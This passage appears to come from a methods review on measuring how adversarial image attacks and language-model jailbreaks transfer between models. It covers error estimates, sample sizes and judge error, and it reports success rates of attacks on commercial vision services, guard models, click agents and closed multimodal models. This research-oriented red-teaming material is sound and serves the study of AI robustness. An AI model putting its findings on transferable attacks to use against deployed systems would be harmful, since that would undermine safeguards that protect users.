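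Cells in the same row share a source and cells in the same column share a target, so it is wrong to use the usual formula for independent measurements, which divides all the variation by the number of cells, ST. If one source is unusually strong, its whole row is too high, and adding more targets to that row doesn't correct the error.

The input term arises because researchers normally test the same images in every cell. If σ² is the variance of a single success or failure, the term lies between σ²/(STN) and σ²/N. It is near the lower limit if each cell's results depend on different images, and near the upper limit if the same images succeed everywhere. This follows from a formula that Owen and Eckles (2012) derived for any number of factors in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*. In a full grid, the formula divides the variance of each effect by the number of separate values the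 effect can take. It divides the variance due to the image alone by N, and the variance specific to each combination of image, source and target by STN.

Suppose a grid has 8 sources, 16 targets and 2,000 inputs, the same size as the one that Awad and colleagues ran. Let σₛ, σₜ and σₛₜ each be 10 percentage points, and let the average success rate be 30%, so that σ² = 30 × 70 = 2,100 squared points. The variance is

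100/8 + 100/16 + 100/128 + input term = 19.5 + (between 0.01 and 1.05)

The standard error is therefore about 4.5 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 21% to 39%. Treating the 128 cells as independent would give a standard error of only 1.5 points. The next table shows what happens when the grid changes, with "Images to craft" counted per attack.

| Sources | Targets | Inputs | Images to craft | Standard error (points) |
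|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 4.4 to 4.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 200 | 1,600 | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| 8 | 32 | 2,000 | 16,000 | 4.0 to 4.1 |
| 16 | 16 | 2,000 | 32,000 | 3.6 to 3.7 |
| 16 | 16 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 3.6 to 3.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 200 | 3,200 | 3.6 to 4.8 |

Cutting the inputs by 90% makes the average only slightly less precise, while doubling the sources improves its precision more than any other change. With 16,000 images to craft, 16 sources with 1,000 inputs each give a more precise average than 8 sources with 2,000. Adding sources is the better choice when they can be downloaded. If the team has to train them, its computing time may be better spent on more targets or more inputs.

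Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, found the same pattern in a simulated study of language models that grade students' writing. Running one model with one prompt five times raised the reliability of the grades from 0.74 to 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Using two models with two prompts each, which takes only four runs, raised it to 0.88.

Researchers have to estimate the formula's three standard deviations from the grid itself, and with few models these estimates are poor. Kishore used three models and estimated the variance between them at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. A grid with three or four sources can't provide a reliable margin of error for sources in general, however many images it uses.

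The formula also treats the models as a random sample from a larger population. Researchers usually pick models because they are popular or easy to run, and several may come from the same family. Eight sources from two families contain less information than eight unrelated ones, so the real error is larger than the formula gives.

If the claim is only about the models in the grid, the three model terms drop out, and the standard error in the example is at most 1 point. That figure is right for a statement such as "the average success rate on this panel was 30%", but too small for a statement about image classifiers in general. Studies often report this smaller margin even when they draw general conclusions.

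The difference between two attacks' averages is usually more precise than either average, because both attacks use the same sources and targets. A strong source raises both results, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. The difference still varies with how much better one attack suits certain models than the other does.

### Leaving out one model at a time

In many grids, the same models serve as both sources and targets. A single unusual model then affects a whole row and a whole column, which the formula above doesn't allow for. Mamede and colleagues dealt with this by using a leave-one-model-out jackknife. They removed one detector from the grid, both as a source and as a target, and recalculated the result. They repeated this for each of the G detectors and measured how much the results varied:

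standard error = √( (G − 1)/G · Σ (result without model g − mean of those results)² )

A small invented grid shows the steps. Three models attack one another with these success rates:

| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10% | 30% |
| B | 20% | – | 20% |
| C | 40% | 30% | – |

The average of the six cells is 25%. Removing A leaves the two cells between B and C, which average 25%. Removing B leaves an average of 35%, and removing C leaves 15%. The squared differences of these three averages from their mean are 0, 100 and 100, so the standard error is √(2/3 × 200) = 11.5 points. Treating the six cells as independent would give a standard error of 4.3 points. In the real grid, removing one detector removes 118 of the 3,540 cells for each attack.

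With this method, Mamede and colleagues estimated that CW-EOT transfers better than AutoAttack by 12.31 points on average (95% interval 9.41 to 15.21). They estimated the effect of sharing a backbone under AutoAttack at 22.34 points (interval 18.88 to 25.80). Both intervals are narrow enough to support the main conclusions, even though the cells depend on one another.

The method has some theoretical support. Lin, Lunde and Sarkar (2020), in *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife*, proved that leaving out one node of a network at a time gives a variance estimate that is, on average, at least as large as the true variance. Their proof covers networks whose links have no direction, but transfer runs from a source model to a target model, so the result applies to a grid only by analogy.

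The jackknife is less trustworthy for a maximum. Lin and colleagues note that its ordinary form already fails for the median, because removing one value may change the median a lot or not at all. A best-source figure has the same problem. If the best source leads by a wide margin, removing it lowers the figure sharply, while removing any other source changes nothing. The 19 statistical tests in the deepfake study all concern averages, and the 64.48% for the strict oracle is given without a margin of error.

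Another option is to resample the grid many times. In the method Owen studied, researchers draw random sets of rows and columns, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the average from the cells where they meet. The spread of the results slightly overstates the error. Resampling individual cells is much simpler but can badly understate the error. In a table of 100 million Netflix film ratings, differences between films contribute about 56,200 times as much to the true variance as they do to the estimate from resampling cells.

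### How much depends on one training run

Two models with the same design and training data can behave differently as sources because training starts from random weights. Katzir and Elovici trained 102 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights, then used two as sources and the other 100 as targets. For each source, they made 100 altered versions of each of 100 images, using the same attack settings, and checked whether matching versions from the two sources had the same outcome.

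The two sources agreed 80% of the time for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones. In many of these cases, both attacks failed. When Katzir and Elovici dropped the altered images that fooled none of the targets, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones.

Easy agreement on images that never transfer inflates the two high figures. The two low figures exaggerate the differences between the sources because they leave out agreements but keep every disagreement. The attack also affects agreement, because it searches for images that only just cross the boundary between two classes, and a small difference between models is enough to put such an image back on the correct side. Attacks that push further past the boundary would probably give more consistent results.

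The experiment compares outcomes for individual images, and average success rates are likely to vary less between training runs. A single run may therefore be enough for an average over many models, but not for an oracle, whose success rate depends on which images each source can cause to be misclassified. Adding retrained copies of a source gives the oracle new images to choose from, which can raise its success rate even though the attacker has no new architecture or data.

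Mamede and colleagues' jackknife includes the effect of chance in training, because each detector was trained only once, but it can't separate that effect from real differences between designs. Training a few of the detectors two or three times would give an estimate of how much variation is due to chance, without repeating the whole grid.

Katzir and Elovici's results also show why extra versions of one image are a poor substitute for extra images. On CIFAR-10, they recorded the share of the 100 targets that each altered image fooled. This share had a standard deviation of 0.19 among versions of the same image and 0.45 across all 10,000 altered images. On handwritten digits, the standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.18, so they learned little more from 100 versions of one digit than they would have from a single version.

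## When the targets are language models or closed commercial systems

In an ordinary grid, testing a saved image on one more target takes a single forward pass. When the target is a commercial service, each test is a paid query, and the researcher can't see the model's architecture, training data or image processing. The provider may also replace the model during the study. If the target answers in text, a person or a second model has to read each answer and decide whether the attack worked, which adds to the expense. Researchers can therefore afford to test only a few source-target pairs, and many of the pairs they test produce almost no successful attacks. Trying the attacks on cheaper targets first can save money, but it can also discard attacks that would have worked on the more expensive ones.

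### What a cell costs

For a target that answers in text, the number of calls is roughly

calls = attacks × sources × targets × inputs × tries × 2

Each test takes two model calls, one to get the target's answer and one to have a second model, the judge, score it. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) crafts attacks on one fixed set of three source models and tests them on 15 multimodal models, which take both images and text. The attacker wants the target to describe one picture as if it were another. For each of 1,000 picture pairs, the target describes the altered picture, and GPT-4o scores how closely this matches the target's description of the other picture. Each attack method therefore needs 15,000 descriptions and 15,000 scores. The paper tests four weak rival methods on only the first 100 pairs, which cuts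 their total calls from 120,000 to 12,000.

Researchers also can't change the architecture or training set of a closed commercial model, so they can make matched comparisons only between sources. Some measurements are impossible too. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), which studies attacks that make models write very long answers, counted words on two closed models because it couldn't get token counts, which determine how much computation an answer takes. It tested 50 images from a single source.

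### Four commercial services in 2022

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked image-recognition services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Alibaba (Aliyun) and Baidu. They tested object recognition on all four services and gender classification on all but Google's, which did not offer it. For each task, they combined sources, training methods and nine attacks into 180 settings, with 200 images in each. Sending each task's 36,000 images to every available service took 252,000 queries in total.

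Even so, crossing architecture with every other factor would have taken too many queries. ResNets of three depths took up 162 of the settings, which left 18 for VGG and Inception, enough for one training setup each. Crossing those two architectures with every option for pretraining and training data would have raised the total to 378,000 queries.

Scoring was difficult because the services use their own labels, and one might label a picture of a baseball "sports". Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels by hand and ignored labels below a confidence cutoff of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun. On the object task, the average misclassification rate was 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for AWS and 6.4% for Aliyun. These rates include any mistakes the services would have made without an attack, and the perturbation budget was large, at about 25/255. The researchers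 advise against using the figures to rank the services.

Several laboratory findings about choosing sources did not hold:

| Laboratory finding | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| VGG networks are the best sources | No architecture was best overall |
| Simpler sources transfer better | VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGGs; ResNet depth made no difference on objects |
| Sources more similar to the target transfer better | On objects, pretraining made the services slightly more likely to repeat the source's wrong label, but slightly less likely to miss the right one |
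| One-step attacks transfer better than many-step ones | This held |

The first two contradictions are weaker than they look. Mao and colleagues' regression results imply an average misclassification rate, across attacks and services, of about 22% for VGG-16 and 14% for both the other three VGGs and the ResNets. VGG-16 may have kept some of its advantage even though the VGG family did not. The two studies also measured simplicity differently. Demontis and colleagues used how much a model's loss varies, while Mao and colleagues used the number of layers.

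The results also suggest using a limited number of queries to compare services and attacks rather than ResNet depths. On the object task, differences between services explained 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding the choice of attack to the regression raised the explained share from 65.6% to 89.9%, and adding ResNet depth raised it no further. But an attack's success on the source model was a poor guide to its success on the services. CW2 fooled the source every time, yet its misclassification rate on the services was 12 percentage points lower than FGSM's. One likely reason is that CW2 looks for the smallest change that works, and larger overall changes transferred better.

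### Two matrices from August 2026

Two recent studies tested open models of the kinds that companies build into commercial products. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked four guard models, which screen images and prompts before another model receives them. The attack makes a guard reject harmless images. It succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard used to craft the images, but only 0.7% to 3.7% on the others.

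Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the guards' image encoders, though they did not test this. Attacks transferred poorly even between LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, which come from the same project. The low rates are weak evidence of security, because the team did not design the attack to transfer. Shi and colleagues consider low transfer an advantage for an attacker who runs a competing service and doesn't want to disrupt their own guard.

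*MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) studied two models that choose where to click on a screenshot. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click misses the correct button or field, and a targeted attack succeeds if it lands on one the attacker chose.

| Source → target | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas → OS-Atlas | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| UGround → UGround | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| OS-Atlas → UGround | 17.01% | 3.37% |
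| UGround → OS-Atlas | 38.56% | 8.71% |

Transfer from UGround to OS-Atlas was more than twice as strong as transfer from OS-Atlas to UGround. OS-Atlas may simply be easier to disturb, since JPEG compression alone lowered its accuracy by 4.95 points and UGround's by only 0.79.

Compression can also affect results on closed targets, because a service may compress images before passing them to its model. Compression reduced the untargeted attack's direct success on OS-Atlas from 75.07% to 19.61%. At the same compression quality, Shi and colleagues' attack on one guard fell only from 78.4% to 71.2%. A low success rate on a commercial service could therefore reflect the service's image processing rather than its model.

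Transfer between multimodal models is sometimes stronger than this. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) found strong transfer among models with about seven billion parameters that review scientific papers. Figures altered using one model consistently raised the scores that other models gave.

### Telling 1% from 3%

When most success rates are close to zero, small samples can't separate them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs about

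n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For success rates of 1% and 3%, this gives 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 independent inputs per cell. With only 100 inputs, the 1% cell would have at least as many successes as the 3% cell about 22% of the time.

If an attack never succeeds in 100 trials, a researcher can rule out true success rates of 3% or more with about 95% confidence, but can't rule out a rate of 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 4.8% for a rate of 3% and 37% for a rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a success.

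These figures assume independent trials. Shi and colleagues tested 100 images from each dataset with ten prompts per image, for 1,000 trials, but an image that fools a guard with one prompt is more likely to fool it with another. If the correlation between prompts for the same image is ρ, the trials are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 9ρ) independent ones, or about 182 when ρ is 0.5. A rate of 0.7% could come from seven images that each worked with one prompt, or from one image that worked with seven.

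Mistakes by the judge make rare successes even harder to measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. If TPR is 90% and FPR is 5%, true rates of 1% and 3% appear as 5.85% and 7.55%. Most of the recorded successes are then false, and telling the two cells apart takes about 3,400 inputs each, compared with 765 if the judge made no errors.

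### How language-model studies choose their grids

Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench in 2024 as a standard way to compare attacks and defences on language models. The attacks, known as jailbreaks, are meant to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. HarmBench's test set has 400 harmful requests, but later studies have often used far fewer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attacks on four open models and had people check the answers. Getting one answer to every HarmBench request for each combination of attack and model would have produced 8,000 answers, so the team used only 100 of the requests. They left out closed models because providers change or withdraw them without notice, and because sending harmful requests often led to account suspensions. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attacks, but only on the Llama and GPT families.

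Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each. They scored the results in three ways but had no separate axis for source models. One attack ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when they counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model judged the content. The team checked 50 of the final answers this attack produced from one model and found that 31 merely repeated the request.

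A language model is not necessarily a reliable judge either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human ratings of 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By its counts, people also rated 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although the paper gives 22% as the share that were harmless. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these answers. They would probably do better on a full set of results, because the sample excludes all answers the first judge rated safe, including most plain refusals.

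The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' comparisons, one attack led another by 32 points, then trailed it by 50 after the team changed how many answers each attack could submit and how one of the attacks searched. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison that counted one method as successful if any of its 392 answers was harmful, while the other method had only one answer. If each answer independently had just a 1% chance of being harmful, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 392 was.

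Models sometimes fail to return an answer. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sent 73 prompts to each of six models, after dropping models that often timed out or crashed. One of the six still timed out on 20 prompts and gave unsafe answers to 49 of the 53 it completed. Its unsafe-answer rate is 92% of completed tests but 67% of all prompts, so readers need to know how many prompts were sent and how many were completed.

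Few of these studies measure transfer between language models. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) is an exception. It tested transfer from four source models to three targets, and its best attack had an average transfer rate of about 43%. All three targets were open models, and two were closely related to source models, so the average is weak evidence of how well attacks would transfer to a closed model with no relative in the grid.

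### When the provider changes the model

Results for successive versions of a commercial model show how much a change during a study could matter. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested the same attacks on older and newer models from three providers. The table shows success rates for five of them:

| Attack | GPT-4o (older) | GPT-5.4 (newer) | Gemini 2.5 (older) | Gemini 3.1 (newer) | Claude 4.6 (older) | Claude 4.7 (newer) |
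|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 4.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| M-Attack | 22.4% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 5.7% | 9.3% | 13.2% |
| FOA | 24.8% | 3.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 13.7% | 15.8% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 39.5% | 5.5% | 14.7% | 11.1% | 21.5% | 23.5% |
| MPCAttack | 38.3% | 6.9% | 19.4% | 17.7% | 20.0% | 22.3% |

If a provider switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 between two tests, the attack tested second would look far weaker than it was. But four of the five attacks did better on the newer Claude, so newer models aren't always harder to attack.

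The first precautions are to request a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, and to run all the attacks in mixed order so that any change to the model affects them equally. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) advises keeping the inputs, random seeds, model version, settings and raw responses, because the same model name and prompt may not produce the same output later. Saved responses are especially useful when the judge is also a closed model, since scoring them again shows whether the judge has changed.

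Researchers can also choose a few anchor cells and rerun them at the start, middle and end of the study. None of these studies tried this, so the argument for it is statistical. Anchor cells should have moderate success rates, because a rate already at zero can't fall. A small set of anchors can detect a major model replacement but not a minor update. By the sample-size formula above, about 40 inputs would usually detect a drop like M-Attack's from 22.4% to 2.1%, but detecting a rise like M-Attack-v2's from 21.5% to 23.5% would take nearly 7,000, or somewhat fewer if researchers repeat the same inputs and count which results changed.

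### Stand-ins and staged testing

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can stand in for a closed one during early tests. A model from the same family seems the best candidate. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) crafts attacks on small open models and tests them on larger ones from the same family. It also tests attacks from a small open model on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which belong to other families.

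There is some evidence that models in the same family respond alike to an attack. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a new attack on five closed models, with 1,000 image pairs for each. The attack beat the best earlier one by 29.1 to 30.7 points on three versions of GPT-5.6, but only 7.3 on Claude Opus 5 and 9.9 on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Testing one GPT-5.6 model would have predicted the gain on the other two, but not on Claude or Gemini. The average gain is 21.3 points if each model counts equally, or 15.7 if each provider does.

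The guard models from one project show that a shared origin doesn't guarantee transfer. Before relying on a stand-in for a closed target, researchers should run a few of the same attacks on both. If the attacks rank in the same order by success rate, the stand-in can help choose attacks even when its success rates are much higher.

Staged testing goes further by running every attack on a cheap target and only the more successful ones on expensive targets. The results for the three providers' models support this approach. Success rates fell by roughly 80% to 90% from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, but the ranking of the five attacks hardly changed. Two other attacks never exceeded 0.1% on any model. Dropping those two and AdvDiffVLM after testing on GPT-4o would have avoided 15 of the 42 tests, and the highest success rate missed would have been 5.4%. But GPT-4o is itself a paid target, so this is only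 indirect evidence for screening on open models.

The first stage has to measure transfer, because a team that screens attacks on the source model alone may drop the one that transfers better. Ran and Zhao compared their untargeted attack with an older one, crafting the images on UGround. On UGround itself, their attack succeeded 72.93% of the time and the older one 42.21%. When they tested the same images on OS-Atlas, their attack succeeded 38.56% of the time and the older one 54.72%.

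Screening sources one at a time can miss useful combinations. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), attacks crafted on each of two sources alone succeeded against GPT-4o about 13% and 16% of the time, but attacks crafted on both succeeded 41% of the time. Adding more sources raised the success rate only to 45%. The paper describes these figures as rounded and descriptive, but the increase from one source to two is large.

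An attack with a low average success rate may still work on inputs where the attack with the highest average fails. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best version of an attack failed on some requests where other versions succeeded. A team that wants to know how many requests are vulnerable to at least one attack should therefore check whether each attack succeeds on requests where the others fail before dropping it.

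Screening also drops some useful attacks by chance. If a team drops every attack with no successes in 100 trials, it will lose 37% of the attacks whose true success rate is 1% and 5% of those whose rate is 3%. It can estimate what the screening missed by sending a few randomly chosen dropped attacks to the closed target along with the attacks that passed.
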